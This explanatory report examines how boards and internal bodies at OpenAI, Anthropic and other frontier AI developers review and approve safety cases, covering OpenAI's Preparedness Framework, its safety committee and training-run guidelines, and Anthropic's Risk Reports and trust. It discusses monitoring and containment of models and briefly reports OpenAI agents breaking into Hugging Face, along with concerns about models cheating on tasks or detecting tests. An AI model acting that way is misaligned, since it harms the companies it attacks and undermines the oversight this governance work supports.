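# Board oversight and approval of AI safety cases at frontier developers

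## What a safety case is and what it means to approve one

A safety case is a written argument, backed by test results and other evidence, for why a system is safe enough to use for a stated purpose in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have long had to write them, and frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, began adopting the method around 2024. The developer's staff write the case, and someone else must then accept it or send it back. At an AI company, that may be a few executives, an internal council, a board committee or the full board. People call the decision "approval" in every case, although these groups' powers differ a good deal.

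### The parts of a safety case

Much of the later work on AI takes its definition of a safety case from *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI that divides a case into four parts. The objective is the top claim, which defines "safe enough". The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones that together imply it, and explains why the evidence supports each. The evidence consists of test results, expert judgements and records of what the developer did. The scope specifies the model, safeguards, users and time period for which the case holds. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

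A safety case concerns one system and has to explain why the evidence about it is enough. A folder of test results lacks that explanation. A checklist showing that the developer kept to its safety framework, the company-wide policy that ties certain dangerous capabilities to certain safeguards, is not a safety case either, because a safety case also has to justify the framework by explaining why a model that stays within it poses no unacceptable risk.

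Buhl and colleagues sketch an example. A developer wants to offer a model with a trillion parameters to anyone who opens a free account.

- **Claim:** the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year.
- **Argument:** the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tries. This divides into a series of capability "red lines", with a smaller claim for each that the model has not crossed it.
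- **Evidence:** the results of capability tests, a report by outside red-teamers (people who try to make the model do harm), the expert consultation that set the red lines, and a forecast of how far better prompting and tools could improve the model after release.
- **Scope:** the case allows for one year of such improvement. Once the model outgrows that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

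Going from test results to the one-in-ten-million figure is the weak step in the argument. It takes a great deal of judgement, because tests show only what the model did under test. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration, and they expect early cases to rest on looser objectives, such as a capability threshold used in place of a measured risk. In any version, a reviewer has to check whether the evidence supports each smaller claim and whether those claims, if true, together establish the main one.

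An argument from inability also stops working once a model is capable enough to do serious harm. The developer must then argue that safeguards would prevent the harm (control), that the model reliably behaves well (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have assessed it as safe (deference). In 2024 Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting any of these arguments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) nevertheless describes control protections: sealed-off computing environments, monitors that watch what a model does, and a judgement at each stage on whether the combined protections match the model's capabilities and access. Anyone who approves such a case has to judge how well the safeguards work, which is harder than comparing a score with a threshold.

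### Where the method comes from, and its proposed route to a decision

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique by University of York researchers, Britain introduced the first formal safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Until then, regulators had mostly prescribed how to design a plant or vehicle and checked that the builder complied. Accidents between the 1960s and 1980s discredited that approach, because a company could follow every rule without examining whether its system was safe. A safety case requires the company to explain why its system is safe. In the nuclear and petrochemical industries, a regulator must accept the case before granting a licence.

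Although the use of safety cases has spread, how well they work is uncertain. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. They also report that critics think safety cases create false assurance because an adequate case is so hard to write or review.

For AI developers that govern themselves, Buhl and colleagues propose that a dedicated team write the safety case, a separate internal team review and approve it, and the company's leadership then use it to decide whether to go ahead. They recommend that developers commit to holding back future generations of models until a case has passed this internal review.

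The middle stage is difficult because reviewers need both independence and competence, and those with more of one often have less of the other. An internal safety team knows the model but works beside the people who wrote the case. An ethics board is more independent but has less time and less hands-on experience. Outsiders can fill part of the gap by supplying evidence, answering particular questions such as whether a test result can be reproduced, or reviewing the whole case. A developer could, for instance, commission an independent review for its board. Experience in other fields suggests that errors and confirmation bias go uncorrected when the reviewing body is weak. Buhl and colleagues support this with sources that include the British inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod. They advise starting with provisional bodies that only comment on safety cases, and giving those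 bodies the power to decide once they have the expertise.

### An objection from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. In older industries, a safety case begins with the design and grows until the system goes out of service. In the AI literature, it mostly appears at the end, to justify deploying a finished model after the developer's tests have found no serious cause for alarm. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe to fly because engineers work to reduce the chance of harm throughout development, with the tests before release only one step among many. For an AI model, the equivalent choices would include which data to leave out of training to limit what it learns about chemical or biological weapons, and whether to build a design that performs better but whose reasoning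 is hidden.

The main reason for using safety cases in AI is that other dangerous industries have used them. Feakins and colleagues also argue that if AI developers drop the practices that made safety cases effective in those industries, the industries' record no longer supports using them in AI. The resulting safety cases could easily become "paper safety", the trade's term for a document that confirms a decision already made.

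This criticism is only partly fair to Buhl and colleagues. They call the safety case a living document and ask developers to begin it when they plan a training run, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the paper briefly raises the subject. The criticism applies more strongly to a company that shows its board a safety case only when the model is ready. By then the board can delay, restrict or refuse the release, but it cannot change what went into the training data without sending the developer back to the start.

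Safety engineers are also more explicit about what a person takes on by approving a case. Some risk always remains after every safeguard, and a named "risk owner" must either accept this residual risk or do more to reduce it. The British standard is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows the owner to stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues find that AI developers accept residual risk only implicitly, through the safety documents that come with a model and through the release itself. They also identify a difficulty peculiar to AI in rating risks, which engineers usually do by combining probability with severity. If the harm is the end of humanity, the severity looks infinite and even a negligible probability gives an unacceptable result. It then matters who decides how much of that risk to tolerate, because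 the decision rests on judgement.

### Training, internal use and public release

A safety case can support three different decisions about the same model: to start or continue training it, to let its developer's employees use it, and to release it to customers or the public. OpenAI divides its process into these stages and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next one. During training, developers know least about how the model will behave, so OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Once employees use the model for practical work, it has wider access, and the company depends more on the model's good behaviour. Public release adds large numbers of users, some of whom will try to misuse the model.

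Written commitments do not cover training, internal deployment and external deployment evenly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal deployment only "in some cases", where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight. Training received separate attention after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The paper describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so a document called a safety case may not meet the full definition. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans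 to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not internal or external deployment.

This partly meets the objection from York, since it brings the argument forward into development. But Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate stages, because choices made in one stage shape the dangers of the next. With separate cases, a board that accepts the case for training a model does not thereby accept the case for releasing it.

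### Proposing, ratifying and the role of a board

The standard account of why one group should propose and another should accept comes from economics. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked how large organisations survive when the people who run them do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions. They divide a decision into four steps, given here with the release of a model as the example:

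1. **Initiation:** somebody generates a proposal. The product and research teams propose a release and attach a safety case.
2. **Ratification:** somebody chooses which proposals go ahead. An approving body accepts or rejects the release.
3. **Implementation:** somebody carries out the choice. Engineers put the model into service.
4. **Monitoring:** somebody measures how the people responsible performed and rewards them accordingly. For a model this would include checking whether the safeguards worked as the case claimed.

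The same people usually initiate and implement decisions, because they have the detailed knowledge. Fama and Jensen call these two steps decision management, and they call ratification and monitoring decision control. Separating management from control matters because managers who gain from a project, and lose little of their own if it fails, will be tempted to propose projects that benefit them at the owners' expense. Nothing stops them if they also ratify their own proposals and judge their own results. One person may still manage some decisions and control others, so long as nobody has exclusive charge of both for the same decision.

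Fama and Jensen find a board of directors at the top of such a system, with the power to hire, pay and dismiss senior managers and to ratify and monitor important decisions. A board committee is a smaller group of directors with a defined task. A familiar example is the audit committee, which is generally made up of directors from outside the company's management and keeps the board in touch with the auditors and finance executives. Similarly, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety and security as a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

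Two features of the theory limit how much reassurance it offers about AI. First, knowledge that is hard to pass on stays with the managers, and Fama and Jensen expect inside managers to be the most influential members of a company board for that reason. A board may thus have formal authority, the right to decide, while those who hold the information have real authority, the effective control of the outcome. Second, the separation protects the residual claimants, who take whatever profit or loss is left after everyone else has been paid. In a large company, these are the shareholders. Fama and Jensen confine their analysis to private organisations that depend on voluntary contracts, but a person harmed by an AI-assisted attack may have no contract with the developer. A board that guards its shareholders well could still accept too much risk on that person's behalf.

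One legal response to this is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. This structure widens what directors must consider when they make a decision, but it does not determine which decisions go to the board.

### Five things called "approval"

What a body can do about a safety case depends on which of five roles it has. A simple way to tell the roles apart is by what happens if the body does nothing.

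| Role | What the body may do | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Accept or reject the proposal | The proposal does not go ahead |
| Holding a veto | Stop a proposal that others have made or accepted | The proposal goes ahead |
| Being consulted | Give advice before the decision | Others decide without the advice |
| Reviewing afterwards | Examine the decision and call for changes | The decision stands |
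| Being informed | Receive the case or the result | The decision stands |

Only the first two are ratification in Fama and Jensen's sense. Consultation helps shape a proposal. Later review is a form of monitoring, which can lead a company to withdraw a model or replace an executive but comes too late to prevent any harm the model has already done. A body that is only informed has no power over the decision, but a body needs that information to do any of the other four things well.

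One procedure often combines several roles. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review that OpenAI set out for training runs in September 2026. A colleague from outside the authoring team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run alone. The board's committee, the SSC, must have access to the case but, on this description, has no veto.

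Company policies often leave the role unclear. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of the policies in force that year, quotes Google DeepMind as saying that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve its response when a model reached an alert threshold. This gives those bodies the power to decide, but the examples named are internal councils, and "such as" leaves open which bodies would act. For Anthropic, the comparison lists "escalation" of high-risk cases to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the shareholders that can elect directors. Escalation could mean anything from requesting a decision to reporting one already made. OpenAI's account of November 2026 is even less specific. It says that determinations "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group, a staff body that examines the evidence and makes recommendations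 to the leadership, and "overseen by" the SSC. On that wording alone, a model could pass from one stage to the next without a vote by either body.

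## OpenAI: from executive sign-off to the board's safety committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm. Under Appendix B, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model after a staff group gives advice. The board can reverse the decision. This account of who decides is more definite than the one OpenAI gave in November 2026.

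The second version of the framework, from April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model at High significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, while one at Critical creates a new kind of danger. Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that may have reached High in cybersecurity and wants to release it to the public.

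### Two reports in place of one safety case

Staff begin with automated tests. Before running them, they choose a score for each test that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals, and they give it the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the resulting scores as a lower bound on what the model can do. The scores go into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them.

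If the model seems likely to cross the threshold, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the release could lead to severe harm, match each to a safeguard, give evidence that the safeguards work, assess the residual risk and note any gaps in the information. For a model that could help attackers, they might claim that attackers cannot get past its refusals, that monitoring will catch misuse before it does too much damage, or that only vetted customers will have access. To support a claim about refusals, they could cite the results of a contest that pays outsiders to get past them.

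Together, the two reports serve much of the purpose of a safety case. Their main claim is always that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Unlike the one-in-ten-million target in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, this standard has no numerical threshold, so the result depends heavily on who judges whether a model meets it. OpenAI also expects most releases to reuse safeguards from earlier ones and to need little new testing. This saves work, but a reviewer then has to check whether an argument written for an older model still holds for a stronger one.

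Under the first version of the framework, a dedicated Preparedness team was responsible for the technical work and reported regularly to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI had spread the work over several teams by April 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts Preparedness as the third safety team that OpenAI has broken up, and adds that the company moved safety back into its research organisation in July 2026. Safety staff who work alongside researchers may understand a model better, but they are also closer to the people who want to release it, which makes the next step, a review by somebody else, more important.

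### What the Safety Advisory Group can recommend

The SAG gets involved before anyone writes a report, because it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, as well as AI agents that only employees use if those agents substantially advance the frontier of capability. It also covers big changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

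The group then reads the Capabilities Report. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation, for which staff might bring in outside evaluators or run laboratory studies. Once it has the Safeguards Report, OpenAI gives it three more options:

- It can find that the safeguards are good enough and recommend release.
- It can ask for further tests of the safeguards.
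- It can find that the safeguards are not good enough, and recommend better ones or a more limited release.

This list does not include an outright recommendation against release. The third option can have the same effect if the safeguards the group asks for do not exist yet. But OpenAI also tells the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk, which encourages the group to look for conditions under which a release could go ahead.

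OpenAI says its leadership can make decisions without a recommendation from the SAG, so the group cannot "filibuster" by withholding one. The leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms that it may renew, and its chair, who makes any final decision on the group's behalf. According to Obsolete, the chair in April 2025 was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years.

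The SAG therefore has an advisory role and depends on the person it advises. It still has some influence because colleagues could find out if the chief executive overruled it. OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasons, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive.

### The chief executive's decision

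The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B defines as the chief executive or that person's designate. This person decides whether to release the model and accepts the residual risk. Feakins and colleagues complained that AI developers accept residual risk only implicitly. OpenAI at least specifies who accepts it, but its list of what it will publish about a release does not include the decision-maker's name.

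The chief executive is bound by a rule that models with High capability must have sufficient safeguards before release, and models with Critical capability must also have them during development. But the chief executive also makes management's final decision on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and decides how much money and staff to spend on them.

The teams that propose a release work for the person who ratifies it, and that person is also responsible for the company's commercial success. Up to this point in the process, nobody outside management has had to agree to anything. Any strong separation between proposing and approving, of the kind Fama and Jensen describe, therefore depends on OpenAI's board.

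### What the committee sees and what the board may reverse

Appendix B has two sentences on the board. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) receives "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports and information from leadership. The board may, "where necessary", reverse a decision or order a different course of action.

| Who | Power under Appendix B | If they do nothing |
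|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses the evidence and recommends | The leadership can decide without it |
| Chief executive or designate | Accepts the residual risk and decides on release | The model stays unreleased |
| Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions and demands information | The decision stands |
| Full board | Reverses a decision or orders another course | The decision stands |

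The board has formal authority to reverse the executive's decision, and OpenAI does not limit this power to particular kinds of decision. But the board may have little time to use it before a release. Appendix B sets no waiting period between the decision and the release, and does not require the committee to have seen the two reports by then. For the hypothetical cyber model, the board might have only days to learn of the decision, understand the evidence and act. If it acted after the release, OpenAI could withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but could not recall weights it had already published.

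The text also predates OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring and refers only to the "OpenAI Board of Directors". The SSC is now a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, so that board presumably also holds the power to reverse decisions. An updated appendix could clarify this.

### From a 90-day panel to an oversight committee

The SSC began with much less power. OpenAI announced it in May 2024, less than ten days after dissolving its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The committee had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board, after which OpenAI would announce which ones it had adopted (Morris, 2024). Its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and, according to Carrier Management (2024), the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the head of security, Matt Knight. The executives who ran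 OpenAI's research and security were thus helping to evaluate their own practices. The committee also had no stated power over releases, unlike the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI had described in 2023, a joint body with Microsoft that approved releases of the most capable models.

In September 2024 the committee recommended changing its own form, and OpenAI agreed. SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* lists four members of the new, independent board committee:

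- Zico Kolter, the chair, who leads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general
- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony

None of the committee's four members was an OpenAI executive. The committee had already reviewed the safety of o1, which OpenAI was then releasing, and would continue to review models during development and after release. It also gained the power to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. OpenAI (2025) repeated this in a February 2025 progress report on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit.

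Two months later, Appendix B omitted the committee's power to delay a release. OpenAI has not withdrawn that power, and the two accounts are compatible, since the committee can delay a release and the full board can reverse the decision behind it. But someone who read only the appendix would think the committee could only review decisions and ask for information.

In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened the committee's position. OpenAI needed agreements with them to adopt a new business structure that would make it easier to raise capital and earn profits. Both made Kolter's oversight a key part of those agreements, Fortune (2025) reported. Until then, the SSC's authority had come from OpenAI's own board. Weakening the committee would now bring the company into conflict with two state governments.

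In the same Associated Press report, Kolter said his committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues" that come with widely used AI, not only threats to humanity's existence. The Preparedness Framework is much narrower. In 2025, for example, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, and it now handles political manipulation through its usage policies. Such matters fall within the committee's remit, but it has no Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report on them unless it asks for something similar.

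### Whether the committee has the final say

Some press coverage describes the SSC as having the "final say over releases". This is right in one sense. If the committee can delay a release until OpenAI has resolved the committee's concerns, and the committee decides when they are resolved, the delay has no fixed end and the chief executive cannot wait it out. In the earlier table of roles, this power counts as a veto.

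Under OpenAI's published procedure, the chief executive makes the final decision on each release. The board's safety committee doesn't have to approve it, but the committee or the board can intervene to stop it. This matters most when the evidence is unclear. If a release required a vote, directors with doubts could withhold approval until executives produced a better case. Because they have only a veto, they must be confident enough in their doubts to stop a product that management has already declared safe.

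The committee's authority over the rules is less clear than its authority over releases. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that it would build an integrated safety framework with criteria for model launches, "approved by the Safety and Security Committee". Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, proposed changes to that framework go to the SAG for a recommendation and then through the ordinary decision process, which ends with the chief executive. The integrated framework announced in 2024 may not be the same document, so this does not prove that the committee lost a power. Still, the 2025 procedure does not require the committee's approval to change the thresholds, and changing a threshold affects every later decision about whether a model has crossed it.

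### The framework for regulators and the Irish board

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for the most serious risks. The newer document covers loss of control and harmful manipulation as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

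The newer framework is somewhat firmer on residual risk. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose risk exceeds acceptable levels until further measures bring it down. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might stop holding. This is close to the scope of a safety case as Buhl and colleagues define it. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update its report to regulators for its most capable models, although it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

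The document adds little about who decides and refers back to Appendix B for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the framework, and the company presents material changes to the SSC "for oversight", which again is weaker than approval.

The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited receives the same changes. This subsidiary is the legal provider of the company's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the EU code. Its directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes", a role that is separate from the SSC's and follows from the subsidiary's legal responsibilities in Europe. The framework does not describe a vote by the Irish directors on individual models, or explain what would happen if they objected to a release that the Foundation's committee accepted. Such a disagreement could matter in practice, because the Irish company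 is responsible for compliance in Europe, while Appendix B gives the release decision to OpenAI's chief executive.

### A rewrite that had not caught up with the models

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, saying that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that dated largely from 2023. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes the accompanying changes in practice: more monitoring throughout development, earlier work on safeguards, stricter protections when OpenAI scales up the later stages of training, and more computing power for studying how models reason. The new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). These changes substantially affect what a safety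 case could contain, but they don't change who approves it.

In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no models with Critical capability and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's Astra model Critical in cybersecurity and still linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI had not promised to update the framework first, but it appears to have reached the higher threshold under rules it had regarded as unfinished for that purpose. The framework's examples of adequate safeguards, for instance, are for High capability only. Reviewers of a Critical model, on the SAG or the board, therefore had less guidance for judging the safety case than reviewers of the hypothetical cyber model would have.

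### Sign-off for training runs

The guidelines that OpenAI published on 28 September 2026 go further than the framework in one respect, by giving individual executives a veto. In the procedure for training runs already described, the research lead or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist each hold one. The written dissent in that procedure is a form of "pre-mortem", an exercise in which people assume that a project has failed and work out why.

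The research leaders in charge of a run have personal responsibility along with the veto. Bu (卜) reports that they should be held accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and the response to any incident. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically, without waiting for an executive's decision.

The case itself would have to cover three technical subjects:

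- **Alignment:** whether training teaches the model to behave as intended. Staff should clean the training data and penalise the model for cheating on tasks. They should also check whether it notices when they are testing it, with a limit beyond which the run cannot continue.
- **Containment:** whether the model could get out. Staff should use versions of the model from the training run itself to attack the sealed-off environments and find the gaps.
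- **Monitoring:** whether someone would notice misbehaviour in time. The Indian Express describes a live system that alerts a person on call, along with records of the model's actions that nobody can alter later.

This arrangement makes it easier to stop a training run than Appendix B makes it to stop a release. Any one of three executives can block a run if unconvinced, whereas nobody below the chief executive can block a release under the older rules. However, the research lead is both responsible for the run and one of its approvers. That leaves the head of safety and the chief scientist as the independent checks, and both belong to the same management.

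The AI commentator thezvi makes a similar objection in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He welcomes the guidelines but would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that no single level of management holds all the power to stop a run. He also thinks OpenAI should count a model's failed attempts to misbehave as incidents, along with attempts it abandons for tactical reasons. He argues that even the full list would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently intelligent system.

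His wish to add the board is consistent with what is known of its role in the process, in which the SSC has access but no vote. That access is still useful because, under the new guidelines, the committee could read the argument for a frontier run while OpenAI could still change how it trained the model. Appendix B, by contrast, mainly concerns releases, and applies during development only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk at that stage.

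It is uncertain how far this binds OpenAI. The company presented the practices as early guidelines and was already implementing them, according to Bu, but it was still working on the framework that would codify them.

### "May be reviewed"

The phrase OpenAI used about the SAG in November 2026 looks like a step back from these documents. Appendix B makes the group responsible for reviewing every release the framework covers and making a recommendation.

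A more innocent explanation is that "may" could mean the SAG reviews some of these decisions and not others, since the November account covers determinations at every stage of a model's life and many of those stages fall outside Appendix B. If so, the older duty to review public releases is unaffected. The phrase "overseen by" the SSC is also consistent with Appendix B, which lets the committee see and review decisions without having to vote on them. But the November account gives no rule for deciding which determinations go to the SAG, and a team in a hurry would have an incentive to decide that its own don't need to.

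### Criticism from former staff

David Robinson helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches before he resigned. In *The Atlantic* in October 2026, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks necessary, and that it relies on strengthening safeguards after problems appear. In a reply reported in CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, OpenAI said that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

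The two statements can both be true. OpenAI held models back in 2026, and Robinson's complaint is mainly about the work done before anyone decides on a launch. He was in a good position to judge that work, but he criticizes a culture and does not identify a release that the SAG or the board should have stopped. If he is right, adding vetoes at the end of the process would help only if the people who hold them could tell a careful report from a hurried one.

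The same month, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed wrote an open letter to the board, the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety, and warned that their dismissal could discourage others from speaking up. OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly, as reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns and attributed them to violations of the company's policies on sensitive information. They agreed with the letter that keeping frontier models open to monitoring requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

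Outsiders cannot tell from this exchange who is right about the dismissals. But the exchange matters to the committee's power to demand information, because directors can only demand what they know to ask for, and they learn that partly from employees willing to raise concerns.

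## Who approves at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers

Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's safety rules, a power that OpenAI's published procedure does not clearly give to its board. But two Anthropic executives normally decide whether the risk is acceptable under those rules, and then inform the board. Google DeepMind leaves approval to internal councils. At Naver, a South Korean internet company that develops its own AI models, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision.

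### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, and 11 others have followed. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

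The Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, is the policy's closest equivalent to a safety case. Each report covers all publicly available models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Staff describe how these models could contribute to a catastrophe, the evidence about what the models can do and tend to do, the safeguards, and the residual risk. They then explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

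Unlike the safety case that Buhl and colleagues describe, a Risk Report covers many models at once, as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication. Buhl and colleagues also want the developer to show that a system is safe enough, while Anthropic's executives could approve a report that found considerable risk if they thought the benefits were large enough. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

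The policy contains a standard closer to the usual one, but as a recommendation to the whole industry. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons, its developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard, but it does not commit to following all its recommendations regardless of what competitors do.

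### From draft to decision

A Risk Report goes through four steps:

1. **Drafting:** Anthropic's experts assess the risks and write the report.
2. **Criticism:** Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.
3. **Approval:** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. They also decide on any plans to develop or deploy models that depend on it.
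4. **Notification:** The two executives promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The people who approve the report are different from the people who write it, but both groups belong to the same management. The Responsible Scaling Officer also has a mixed role, which includes making sure the safety work has enough resources, interpreting the policy, and approving decisions made under it. Someone who has spent months trying to make the safeguards work may find it hard to conclude that they don't work.

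Of the five kinds of approval described earlier, the board's role is to be informed. Directors receive the report that the executives approved and the objections that the executives heard, which is more informative than a summary alone. But they receive these after the decision, and the policy has no waiting period in which they could object before the decision takes effect.

The board's role can be even smaller for a single model. If Anthropic finishes a much stronger model a month after its last Risk Report, it can release the model without waiting for the next full report, which might be five months away, but it must publish an analysis of the model's risks at release. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve the release, but the policy does not require the board to see the analysis first. For a risky model that only employees use, Anthropic has 30 days after recognising the danger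 to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report must then explain how the company decided to use the model and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

The board's regular power is to approve changes to the policy itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the changes, and the board consults the trust before approving them. If Anthropic followed this procedure in February 2026, its board approved the rewrite that withdrew the company's earlier pledge to pause. The first version of the policy also required the board to approve evaluations in advance. Anthropic dropped this requirement in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical.

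### When the board and the trust must both agree

The executives can approve a Risk Report alone unless what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, in which case the board and the trust must both explicitly approve it. In such an analysis, Anthropic might argue that releasing a model that could help a small group build a biological weapon would add little danger, because the group could use a competitor's model that is already on sale and could do the same.

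This is ratification in Fama and Jensen's sense, because the report fails if either body does nothing. It is also the only place in the policy where the trust votes on whether to accept the risk from Anthropic's models.

Every developer can argue that its own release changes little given what the others are doing, so the argument deserves extra scrutiny. Each could be correct even while all of them together make the world much more dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. If an Anthropic report relies partly on this argument, Anthropic requires it to compare the company's models and safeguards with those of competitors, and to describe what the company has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

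The exception depends on somebody recognising that it applies. The policy does not define "a major role", and it leaves judgement calls about interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two executives who would otherwise approve the report without a vote. An officer confident in a release could sincerely regard the comparison with competitors as a minor part of the case. The directors and trustees could disagree once they received the report, and employees could report a suspected breach, but the company might already have released the model by then.

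### How the trust elects directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of people who own no shares in Anthropic and choose their own new members. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that the trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. In October, the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined Bernanke and the national security specialist Richard Fontaine on the trust, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

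The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which carries no right to profits and serves mainly to elect and remove certain directors. Anthropic introduced this power gradually after 2023, as time passed and the company raised more money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes the Class T directors as a majority of the board's authorised members.

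*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists the board seats under the charter in force before the share sale. The trust elects four of the seven directors. Common shareholders elect two, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are chief executive and president. Investors holding voting preferred stock elect the last one.

The trust had the right to fill four board seats, a majority, but one was empty when loops wrote in October. Jay Kreps had resigned in May, and by not replacing him the trust had given up its majority of the votes. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. On loops' reading of the charter, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest. He could therefore have had the deciding vote if the two groups had disagreed about whether to overrule his own decision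 on a release.

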